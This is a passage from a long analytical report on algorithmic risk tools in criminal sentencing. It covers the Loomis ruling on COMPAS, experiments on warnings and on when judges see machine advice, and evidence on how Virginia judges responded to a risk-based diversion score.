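- The developers intended COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Loomis's report already contained a warning from the department that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of the sentence or whether to imprison him. Horne had that page in front of him and still cited the score when he ruled out probation. The justices took the warning as evidence that Horne had known the score's limits.

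### What a secret formula hides

Loomis could check the data entered into COMPAS but not how the software turned it into a score. Suppose a report lists 12 arrests and the correct number is 9. The defence can correct the entry, but unless somebody runs the software again, neither the lawyer nor the judge can tell whether the score should fall from 8 to 5 or stay at 8. With a published points scale, anyone in the courtroom could recalculate the score.

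A secret formula also makes it hard for a judge to avoid counting the same fact twice. Horne explained that the score reinforced what he had already concluded from Loomis's record. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, so the reinforcement may have come largely from that same record.

The justices had the same trouble. Loomis thought that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor in itself. The state replied that the tool only compared each man's result with those of other men. The justices approved the use of sex without finding out who was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that "this court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Northpointe had offered a brief explaining the tool, and her colleagues had refused it. A trial judge is unlikely to get these answers from a page of warnings when a supreme court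 could not get them from briefs and oral argument.

Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. This suggests that the secrecy does not protect an unusually good formula, which might have justified it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the company, now called Equivant, still provides only limited documentation.

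### What a warning leaves out

All five Wisconsin warnings apply equally to every defendant, so the judge reads the same text whether the score is right or badly wrong. She learns that the tool may make mistakes, but not whether it has made one in this case.

Suppose a tool labels 100 defendants high-risk, of whom 60 would reoffend and 40 would not. A judge heeds the warnings and ignores 25 of the labels, but she has nothing to help her choose which. On average she will discard 10 wrong labels and 15 right ones, which makes her predictions worse. Her predictions improve only if more than half of the labels she discards are wrong, and for that she needs information about the individual defendants.

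A general warning could still help a judge who trusts the tool too much in every case. If she believes that the label is right nine times in ten and learns that the true figure is six in ten, she should give it less weight. But the Wisconsin warnings contain no figures. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes this its first complaint and predicts that the warnings will fail. Judges read that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants who did not reoffend at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Northpointe disputes that analysis, but a judge who has seen neither the finding nor the rebuttal cannot tell whether to discount a score slightly or heavily.

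The Harvard comment adds that judges are under pressure to use the scores because some states require them and prominent legal bodies endorse them. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the legal scholar Danielle Citron's more basic worry that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect that the system is malfunctioning.

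### Experiments with the Wisconsin warnings

Both tests of the warnings used lay people, and neither involved sentencing. The larger one, reported in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021), had 878 American participants with jury experience and used 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants first decided on bail unaided, then saw a machine's prediction with or without the warnings.

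The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend. The warnings did not change whether participants granted bail, and participants became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

These results are compatible because bail in this experiment was a yes-or-no choice. Someone who detains anybody above a 50 percent risk will still detain a defendant after lowering her estimate from 70 to 60 percent. A prison term can change by a month at a time, so the same shift might shorten a sentence, and the bail result may understate the effect of warnings at sentencing. But a warning that slightly shortens every high-risk defendant's sentence hasn't helped the judge identify which scores are wrong.

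Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tested stronger versions of the warnings. Using plain language made no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the machine was, having them make their own decision before seeing the prediction, or adding more cases of violent crime. When participants received feedback and a reward for correct answers, the warnings had a small and statistically weak effect.

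Participants clearly followed the advice less only when the researchers added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and rewards, but they moved away from it more when it was closer to the truth. They did worse than the judge in the invented example, who discarded right and wrong labels in proportion to their numbers. The reason is unclear, but perhaps the accurate predictions were often the surprising ones, so people looking for something to distrust picked those.

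Vaccaro and Waldo ran the other test, using COMPAS scores. They recruited 225 people through an online job platform and showed each one profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They earned a dollar, and two more if they got over 65 percent right. A third of the participants saw only the profile, a third also saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw both with the Wisconsin warning about minority offenders.

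| Who made the predictions | Correct |
|---|---|
| People with the profile only | 54.2% |
| People with the profile and score | 51.0% |
| People with the profile, score and warning | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

The differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. When Vaccaro and Waldo asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the warning.

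This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 75 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants saw only one of the five warnings, and overall accuracy is an imprecise measure of whether a warning about racial bias worked. The scores had not changed accuracy much either, so there was little for a warning to improve.

People did use the scores, though. In a second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo raised each score by three points for one group and lowered it by three for another, within the limits of the scale. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 5.96 out of ten on average, and the second rated the same defendants at 3.88. Neither group saw a warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would have reduced this anchoring on the scores.

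### When warnings do help

Warnings have reduced people's reliance on bad AI advice outside the courtroom. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants sorted pictures of tissue samples in a fictitious medical task, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than those who read that it was right 80 percent of the time. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In a third, however, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

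These warnings probably worked better because of the task. The right answer depended on the proportion of dark and light cells in the picture, so anyone who took the warning seriously could look again and see the mistake. Judges cannot check a prediction of reoffending this way, because the outcome is not yet known.

The judge can check the facts behind the score, however, and a court could base its notice on them. In the burglary case described earlier, a warning that the score does not account for drug treatment would help the judge more than all five Wisconsin warnings. The notice could also state how often people with this label reoffend locally. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. That would give an appeal court something to review, although a busy judge could use the same explanation in every case.

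### Lay participants and real judges

It is uncertain how far these results apply to judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that lay participants in such studies typically make predictions, while experts make decisions, but argues that the studies can still reveal general patterns. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that participants usually see a few tidy, relevant facts, whereas judges must also deal with police reports, victims' statements and loosely structured clinical assessments.

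Legal training alone does not close the gap. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal, varying a precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that when they later repeated the experiment with students, the students followed precedent more than the judges had, and a sympathetic defendant swayed them less. Spamann and Kloehn concluded that students should not stand in for judges in such research.

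The gap between professionals and lay people may be smaller for anchoring. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, a house's asking price influenced estate agents' valuations almost as strongly as those of business students. Warnings could work better or worse on judges than on participants in experiments. Judges have practice in discounting expert reports, which should help. But the warning is new to a participant, while a Wisconsin judge sees the same five points in report after report and may soon stop reading them.

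A decade after the Loomis ruling, there seems to be no published test of Loomis-style warnings on sitting judges. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025), the nearest recent work, examines how far these professionals trust algorithmic advice, but not how warnings affect that trust.

Researchers have tested a different kind of warning on Wisconsin judges in civil cases. They found cases in which one side's lawyer had donated to the judge's election campaign, and sent a random selection of these judges a letter that pointed out the conflict and asked them to step aside. The judges who got the letter disclosed the connection in court records much more often, but they were no more likely to give up the case. They had personal reasons to keep the case, which a judge reading about COMPAS does not have. Still, a judge could respond to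 the *Loomis* warnings in the same way, by noting the score's limits on the record and then passing the sentence she already had in mind.

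## Showing the recommendation before or after the judge decides

Wisconsin puts its warnings in the same report as the score, so the judge reads both before she settles on a sentence. A court could instead withhold the score or the recommended sentence until she has written down her own sentence. The experiments on how seeing a number early affects sentences included legal professionals, but those on when to show people software's advice used only lay people. Most of the experiments on timing were also about guilt, bail or parole rather than sentencing.

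### How a number seen first affects the sentence

A recommendation that the judge reads before the case file can give her a number to start from and change which facts she looks for. If the recommendation is 36 months, she may read a burglar's file for reasons to give him three years, and his two old thefts will stand out. If it is 12 months, she may pay more attention to his guilty plea. Even if she later decides to ignore the recommendation, she can't reread the file as if she had never seen the number.

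*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports four studies in which experienced legal professionals considered a sentencing demand before choosing a sentence. In the first study, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told participants that chance had determined it, and in the third, participants threw the dice themselves. In all three, sentences moved towards the demand, and expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. In the fourth, incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for participants who had seen a high demand than for those who had seen a low one, which fits the idea that the demand affects which facts people look for.

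The anchoring effect can be large. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered his demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months, which is more than a third of the difference between the demands.

Later work has challenged the explanation for anchoring more than the effect itself. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people start from an anchor and adjust away from it in one direction, as a common account assumes. A research synthesis quoted by Palo Alto University concludes that no single theory yet covers the findings on legal decisions. It also found that anchoring seems weaker when several prominent numbers are present. A judge may also hear the sentences that the prosecution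 and the defence want, so the software's number may have less influence in court than a lone number has in an experiment. Those requests can still anchor the judge if the court hides the software's recommendation.

A recommendation also differs from a throw of the dice because it contains information. The synthesis suggests giving decision-makers the average award in similar cases as a useful anchor. A judge who moves towards her colleagues' average may be correcting a quirk of her own. But she would probably also move towards a recommendation that was wrong because a clerk had entered the wrong drug weight.

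### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) compared showing the recommendation before a decision with showing it after, in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk in Catalonia. Officials see the software's rating first and then confirm or change it. By one count, they disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time.

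In the first experiment, 150 lay people in Spain read three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all supported the same conclusion, and participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. One group of 76 saw an AI rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other 74 gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI rating. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its ratings to be right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

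| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Wrong advice: when confirming or changing the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Right advice: own judgment, both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The 66.2 percent who answered correctly did so before they saw the bad advice. After seeing it, at least 17 of those 49 people gave up the correct answer, and the remaining difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Judging first therefore did little to improve the final decision, which is the one that would count in court.

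Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the wrong rating, while 32 moved to "medium". Those 32 behaved like the judge in the earlier example who rejected 36 months as too harsh and settled on 30. They had some reason to hedge, because the AI had just been right twice and nobody had told them how reliable it was.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong in three cases. Participants gave their own judgments of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, those who judged first averaged 18 and those who saw the AI's rating first averaged 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. When the AI was correct, the order no longer made a significant difference, so the advantage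 of seeing good advice first may not be robust. Final decisions were again poor in both groups. Of those who judged first, 31.3 percent were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw its rating first.

These experiments may understate the harm of showing advice early, because both groups read the witness statements before they saw the AI's rating. If a risk score appears on the first page of a file, it may influence how the judge interprets everything after it.

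Other studies found some benefit in judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's assessment and then answered again were the most accurate, doing better than those who saw the assessment first or not at all. However, people with advice still did worse than the algorithm alone. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered first followed fewer wrong suggestions, although they still followed some.

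### How often people change a first answer

People who answer first may also ignore good advice. In a study set in the context of bail, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 lay Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether 50 real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right for 68 percent of defendants, and could change their answer.

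Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent. This figure understates how willing they were to change their predictions, because they had already agreed with the program 72 percent of the time. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer 340 times, or 23 percent. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, but would have reached 68 percent if they had copied the program every time.

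The published totals also show how the mistakes overlapped. Out of every 100 first predictions, the approximate split was:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 50 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 22 |

Someone who always knew which side to believe in a disagreement would have been right 78% of the time. The participants gained one to two of the 18 available percentage points, because they rejected most of the good advice and accepted some of the bad.

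Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make people more responsive to the program, with 20 participants in each new group. Telling them after every case whether the defendant had reoffended and paying them for correct answers each made no difference. Paying them to agree with the program roughly doubled the share of predictions they changed. That strengthens the case for asking judges to give brief reasons whether or not they follow the recommendation.

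People stuck to their answers here but abandoned correct ones in the Spanish experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that the Americans knew the program was wrong about a third of the time. They also had to choose between yes and no, while the Spanish participants could move to "medium" without fully changing their minds. A judge choosing a prison term can move toward a recommendation in even smaller steps, so the Spanish task is closer to sentencing in this respect.

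### When people cannot tell that advice is wrong

A doctoral thesis by Estévez Almenzar (2025), *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, varied the quality of the advice. Lay participants read prisoner profiles of 23 facts each and estimated whether the person would commit a violent crime within two years of release. They answered first, then saw a machine's estimate and could revise their answer. Each version of the experiment had 20 participants.

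A machine that was right 95 percent of the time raised participants' accuracy by four or five percentage points, while one that was right half the time had no effect on average. One that was right only 5 percent of the time cut accuracy from 71 to 58 percent on easier cases and from 54 to 39 percent on harder ones. A faulty update or a reversed scale could produce such a tool, though no court would knowingly keep it. Participants rated all three machines about equally useful, so they would not have reported a problem.

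Participants did better in a parallel task where they could see the answer for themselves, deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. With easy pairs, they recognised that the worst machine was bad and mostly ignored it, so their accuracy fell only from 64 to 61 percent. A judge can't check a prediction of reoffending this way, so the task with prisoner profiles is the better guide to what would happen in court.

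The thesis also gives a reason for caution about relying on the judge's first answer. On the easier profiles, people working with the worst machine gave correct first answers 71 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for people working with the best one. They gave these answers before seeing the machine's estimate for that prisoner, so its estimates for earlier prisoners had probably influenced them. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant. A judge who sees hundreds of recommendations a year may likewise learn to predict them, which could make the sentence she chooses before seeing one less independent.

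Estévez Almenzar tested a short practice round as a remedy. Another 240 people judged five profiles alone and then compared their answers with the machine's. Half of them also learned what the prisoners later did. On harder cases, the worst machine lowered accuracy by 8 points among people who had seen these outcomes and by 13 among those who had not, compared with 15 without practice. On easier cases, it lowered accuracy by 11 points in both groups, compared with 13 without practice. Overall, practice had no statistically significant effect on how much the machine's advice changed accuracy. A court could give judges practice with outcomes for risk scores, at least using old cases in which the defendant was released, but not for sentence recommendations, which have no outcome to be compared with.

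### Explaining the tool's bias

Explanations are a popular alternative, but the newest test in this field gives little support for using them to catch errors. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 lay Americans decided whether to grant parole to candidates with profiles adapted from Florida records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and which factors contributed to the bias. The researchers invented the recommendations and charts, and the advice was right half the time.

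Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions, so the charts did not make them more accurate. They agreed with the AI in 58.9 percent of cases without the chart and 56.6 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated the system less usable with the chart, giving it 65 out of 100 compared with 73 without it.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. They calculated the difference in each participant's accuracy between black and white candidates, which averaged 26.6 points without help, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the AI and the chart. However, the number of decisions doubled at each step, and differences calculated from few decisions tend to be large by chance. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time regardless of race will show an average difference of about 27 points over 8 decisions,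 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. A group with no racial bias would therefore have produced much the same decline. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers should not matter, but the published figures are little evidence that the charts helped.

Even a perfectly accurate chart of this kind would have the same weakness as the Wisconsin warnings, because a judge who learns that the AI is too harsh on black candidates still doesn't know whether it is too harsh on this one.

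### Deciding first, then seeing the advice

Under the simplest rule, the judge records a sentence before the software shows its own. She has to read the past decisions herself, so the court loses much of the time the software was meant to save. The rule also wastes good advice when judges stick to their first answer, as the Americans in the bail experiment usually did.

A judge who knows she will see a recommendation may also jot down a rough figure and wait for it. The court could make that harder by asking her to list the main facts behind her initial sentence. If she then changes the sentence, she could name the fact she had overlooked or misjudged. The participants who retreated to "medium" had learned no new facts about the defendant, only that a machine disagreed. A judge may have a legitimate reason to change her sentence if her colleagues usually give less in such cases, but she should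 have to write that reason down.

Even if the rule does not improve the final sentence, it leaves a record of how far the recommendation moved the judge. If the judge does not record a sentence before seeing the recommendation, nobody can tell that a sentence of 30 months would have been 24 without it.

### Advice only on request

A court could let judges open the recommendation when they want it. This takes the least time and does not interfere with experienced judges, but none of the experiments above tested it, so arguments for or against it rely on inference.

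The main problem with showing the recommendation only on request is that a judge who is confident and wrong has no reason to ask for it. Unsure judges will ask, but they may also be the least able to tell whether the advice is sound. In the photograph task, the worst machine lowered people's accuracy by 3 points on easy pairs and 16 on hard ones. A judge in a hurry might request the recommendation as soon as she opens the file, which would bring back the problem of seeing it first. A court can prevent that by locking the recommendation until she has recorded a sentence.

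Letting judges choose whether to see the recommendation also does little for consistency. If one judge always looks at it and another never does, two similar defendants may get different sentences for that reason alone.

### Advice only when the two differ

The software could also alert the judge only when her sentence is far from the one it recommends. This would direct her attention to the cases where a second look might help. In the American bail experiment, such a system would have raised an alert in 28 of every 100 predictions. The person was wrong in 18 of those 28 and the program in 10, so most alerts would have been useful.

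But the 22 cases in which both were wrong, more than half of the participants' mistakes, would have triggered no alert. Such errors are likely when the judge and the software rely on the same incomplete record. The lack of an alert might also make a judge more confident in a wrong decision. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people became more confident when the program agreed with them, and a judge would soon learn that no alert means agreement.

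For prison terms, the court must also decide how big a difference should trigger an alert. With a two-month threshold, the judge will see alerts constantly and may start choosing sentences that avoid them, while with a two-year threshold she will rarely see one. Alerts like those in Jiangsu would probably put less pressure on a judge if her superiors could not see them.

Agudo and colleagues suggest instead that the person decide, the AI give a second opinion, and an independent auditor or committee settle any disagreement. In a court, this could be a second judge, who would need time to read the file only in disputed cases. It is unclear whether she would favour the first judge or the AI. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, gave 1,735 and then 1,731 Japanese lay people murder cases in which a judge and an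 AI disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant or suspend the sentence. Participants favoured neither, even when the defendant had killed a husband who abused her. A judge reviewing a colleague's decision might be less neutral, so the court could show her both proposed sentences without saying which came from the software.

The best order also depends on what the court wants from the tool. If it mainly wants similar sentences for similar cases, showing the recommendation first may work better, because judges tend to move towards a number they have seen. But they will probably do so even when the number is wrong. A court that expects its judges to catch those errors should have them write down a sentence before they see the recommendation, but it should not assume that this alone will keep the errors out of the final sentence.

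## How often judges follow sentencing recommendations

The best evidence on how sitting judges respond to a tool's recommendations comes from Virginia, whose sentencing commission has kept records of felony sentences since 1995. When the state's risk score led to a recommendation against the usual jail or prison term, judges followed it less than half the time.

### How Virginia's risk score works

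In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The sentencing commission built a risk score to identify whom to divert, tried it in six judicial circuits and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002.

According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019 draft; published in a journal in 2024), the score covers people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes anyone with a past or present violent conviction, anyone who sold large quantities of cocaine, and anyone whose offence carries a mandatory term.

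A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet and adds up points for the offence, age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been incarcerated as an adult five or more times adds only nine. A defendant who scores below the cutoff is marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, directly beneath the entry for the guideline sentence. The alternative punishment is probation or a shorter stay in jail if the guideline sentence is more than 12 months, and no jail if it is 12 months or less.

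Judges are free to reject a recommendation for diversion. They must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but when the diversion box is ticked, diversion also counts as within them, so a judge can choose diversion or the usual guideline sentence without giving reasons. The worksheets show how a defendant's risk of reoffending ranks against others', but not how likely he is to reoffend.

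The score ranks people only slightly better than chance. Its AUC is 0.58, where 0.5 is a coin toss, according to the *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the published version. People convicted of similar nonviolent felonies are hard to tell apart, and the simple points system isn't the main problem, since a much more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built for comparison reached only 0.59.

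### What the ticked box changed

Defendants below the cutoff would get lighter sentences than those above it even without the tool, because they tend to have shorter records. Stevenson and Doleac therefore used regression discontinuity, a method that looks for a jump at the cutoff. A defendant one point below the cutoff hardly differs from one just above it, except that the first has a ticked box, so if sentences jump there, the box is probably the reason. The method would fail if prosecutors lowered the scores of favoured defendants to get them under the cutoff, but there was no jump there in defendants' age, race, sex or prior convictions.

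Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The appendix to the published version has almost the same figure for sentence length, but with a margin of error that extends almost to a difference of zero. The difference was 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months.

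Judges diverted only 44 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended for diversion. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found a similar rate of 42 percent in 2016. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that rates for individual judges ranged from around 20 percent for the strictest to almost 70 percent for the most lenient.

The agreement rate is a poor guide to the tool's influence because many judges who followed the recommendation would probably have passed the same sentence without it. Judges diverted 44 percent of defendants recommended for diversion, but according to the 2019 draft, they also diverted 16 percent of those with no recommendation. At the cutoff, the recommendation changed the chance of incarceration by only 6 percentage points. This figure isn't exactly comparable with the diversion rates, since a short jail term can count as diversion.

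Judges did not choose all of these sentences themselves. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecutor and the defence often agree on the sentence first. They can see the score while they negotiate.

### Why judges refused

In Garrett and Monahan's survey, a strong majority of Virginia judges accepted that the risk of reoffending should count when they sentence eligible offenders. A strong majority also said they lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Judges used alternative sentences more where treatment was available locally. A judge who wants to order drug treatment can't if her county has none, so not ordering it doesn't show whether she trusts the risk score.

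Other judges distrusted the tool. One admitted to paying the worksheets very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Some didn't fully realise the tool was available, which is less surprising given that judges had received almost no training.

Pennsylvania's judges seem to have been even less interested in their state's sentencing tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studies their resistance. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their most common reason for ignoring the tool was that it wasn't helpful. It was unhelpful partly because activists, lawyers and academics had pressed the state's sentencing commission for years to remove parts of it.

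### No fall in imprisonment or reoffending

The jump at the cutoff doesn't tell us whether the tool reduced imprisonment overall. To find out, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible with ineligible defendants before and after July 2002. If sentences in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, any extra change among eligible defendants is due to the tool. Economists call this difference-in-differences. The results changed slightly between the draft and the published version:

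| Effect of adopting the tool | 2019 draft | Appendix to published version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | No significant change | +1.0 point, not significant |
| New felony conviction within three years | About +1 point, significant | +0.8 points, not significant |
| Sentence length, under-23s relative to older defendants | About +12% | About +12% |
| Sentence length, Black relative to white defendants | No significant change | About +4%, not significant |

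The tool did not do what Virginia adopted it to do. The share of eligible offenders who got diversion fell from 34 to 33 percent, according to the 2018 brief by Stevenson and Doleac.

This is compatible with the jump at the cutoff because judges also reacted when no recommendation appeared. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The guidelines never recommended longer sentences for anyone in this group, but judges apparently read the lack of a recommendation as a warning. A court that adopts a tool to reduce imprisonment should therefore track the sentences of defendants the tool doesn't recommend for leniency.

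Shifting jail time from low scorers to high scorers ought to have reduced crime, even with the same number of people locked up. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix has 18 estimates of the effect on reoffending, using different measures and follow-up periods, and none shows a clear fall. The only two statistically significant estimates are rises, but they use the same measure on overlapping groups, so I consider them weak evidence that reoffending increased.

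One plausible explanation is that the score predicted little and that judges declined to act on age, one of its most important inputs. A less plausible explanation is that jail made high scorers more likely to offend later, which cancelled out the benefit of keeping them off the streets. The draft has evidence against this, because defendants just above the cutoff, who spent more time locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing and 6 points less likely within seven years.

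### Leniency towards the young

Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a defendant's risk score, but judges tend to treat it as a reason for leniency. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get diversion than older ones. The gap appeared both among defendants with a recommendation and among those without one.

Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges who were lenient with young defendants misjudged their risk. Courts have long treated young people as less to blame because they are immature and impulsive. If judges are following that tradition, earlier studies overestimated how much a tool could improve on their decisions, because those studies counted every departure from the predicted risk as an error.

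The appendix also includes a simulation in which judges always follow the recommendations. If every defendant recommended for diversion had stayed out of jail, the incarceration rate among eligible offenders would have fallen by 19 percentage points. But incarceration of defendants under 23 would have risen by 12 points relative to older defendants, compared with about 4 in reality. Under a milder rule, which gave a year in jail to recommended defendants who faced prison, the overall rate would have fallen by 7 points and the relative increase for the under-23s would have been 8. According to the abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), strict adherence would likewise have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Someone who thinks 20-year-olds deserve a second chance will therefore see the judges' departures from the recommendations as a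 partial success.

### The tool's influence faded

The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of recommended defendants who got diversion also gradually fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017.

The novelty and the reminders from early training may have worn off, or judges may have tried the score and found it useless. Either way, a court evaluating the tool after two years would have overestimated its lasting influence. The Malaysian figure of one case in three may also overstate lasting influence.

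### Race

Race isn't an input to the score, but several inputs are correlated with race. Among defendants facing prison with the same guideline sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to score as low risk. Prior incarceration and employment contributed most to the difference in scores, followed by sex and marital status. Virginia later dropped the socio-economic inputs, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed racial disparities.

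They also found no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap in sentences statewide, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, and they continued to do so when they had the score. According to the appendix, Black defendants got sentences about 12 percent longer in the first two years, among defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

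The 2019 draft reports a worse result for the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the score. Their sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because their measure of responsiveness was noisy and these judges may have been unusual in other ways.

### The Tulane study

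A second study of the tool had more favourable results. Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar at Tulane University, and two co-authors examined over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports that a recommendation made low-risk offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Jail terms fell by nearly a month on average. Judges usually treat women more leniently than men, and the recommendations also narrowed that gap.

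When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges rejected the recommendation disproportionately often for Black defendants. Black offenders were 6 percent less likely to get probation than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

A tool can therefore make recommendations at equal rates for two groups and still widen a gap between them. Suppose it recommends diversion for 50 of 100 white defendants and 50 of 100 Black defendants, and judges follow 25 of the recommendations for white defendants and 20 of those for Black defendants. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) studies how to design advice that stays fair even when judges follow it selectively, and tests the idea in a simulation using 22,433 Virginia sentencings by 206 judges. The simulation makes the strong assumption that judges would treat a redesigned tool exactly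 as they treated the old one.

Ho reported that about 14 percent of defendants reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for diversion, compared with 25.71 percent when the judge jailed the defendant instead. Ho concluded that following the tool's recommendations reduces both incarceration and recidivism.

The size of the difference is unclear. Kasavaraju, in *Sentencing Fairness and Crime Prediction*, cites the same working paper for figures of 14.11 and 17.32 percent, a gap of about 3 points rather than 12. The two accounts may draw on different versions of the paper or define the comparison differently.

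Even the larger gap wouldn't prove that the judges who refused were wrong. Suppose the tool recommends 1,000 defendants for diversion, judges divert 440 and jail 560, and jail has no effect on anyone's later behaviour. If the judges notice signs of danger that the worksheet omits, such as threats to a witness, they will jail the riskier defendants. About 62 of the 440 diverted defendants (14 percent) and 144 of the 560 jailed defendants (25.71 percent) might then reoffend. These rates match the published ones, even though the judges in this example were good at spotting risk.

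The same rates could arise if the two groups were equally risky and jail made people more likely to reoffend, as Ho's conclusion requires. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs similar defendants who got different sentences for reasons unrelated to their risk. Defendants near the cutoff come close to meeting that condition, and those who faced more incarceration had fewer new charges. This suggests that at least part of Ho's gap reflects whom the judges chose to jail. It doesn't show that they chose well, which is easier to test in studies of bail.

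### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ mainly in whom they count, and their results are more similar than their headlines suggest. Both found that a recommendation made diversion more likely and that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with similar scores.

An invented example shows how both can be right about jail. Of 1,000 eligible defendants, 500 are low-risk and 500 are not. Before the tool is introduced, judges divert 190 of the low-risk defendants and 110 of the others. Afterwards they divert 220 and 80. A researcher who looks only at low-risk defendants finds that diversions rose by 16 percent, while one who looks at all defendants finds that the total stayed at 300.

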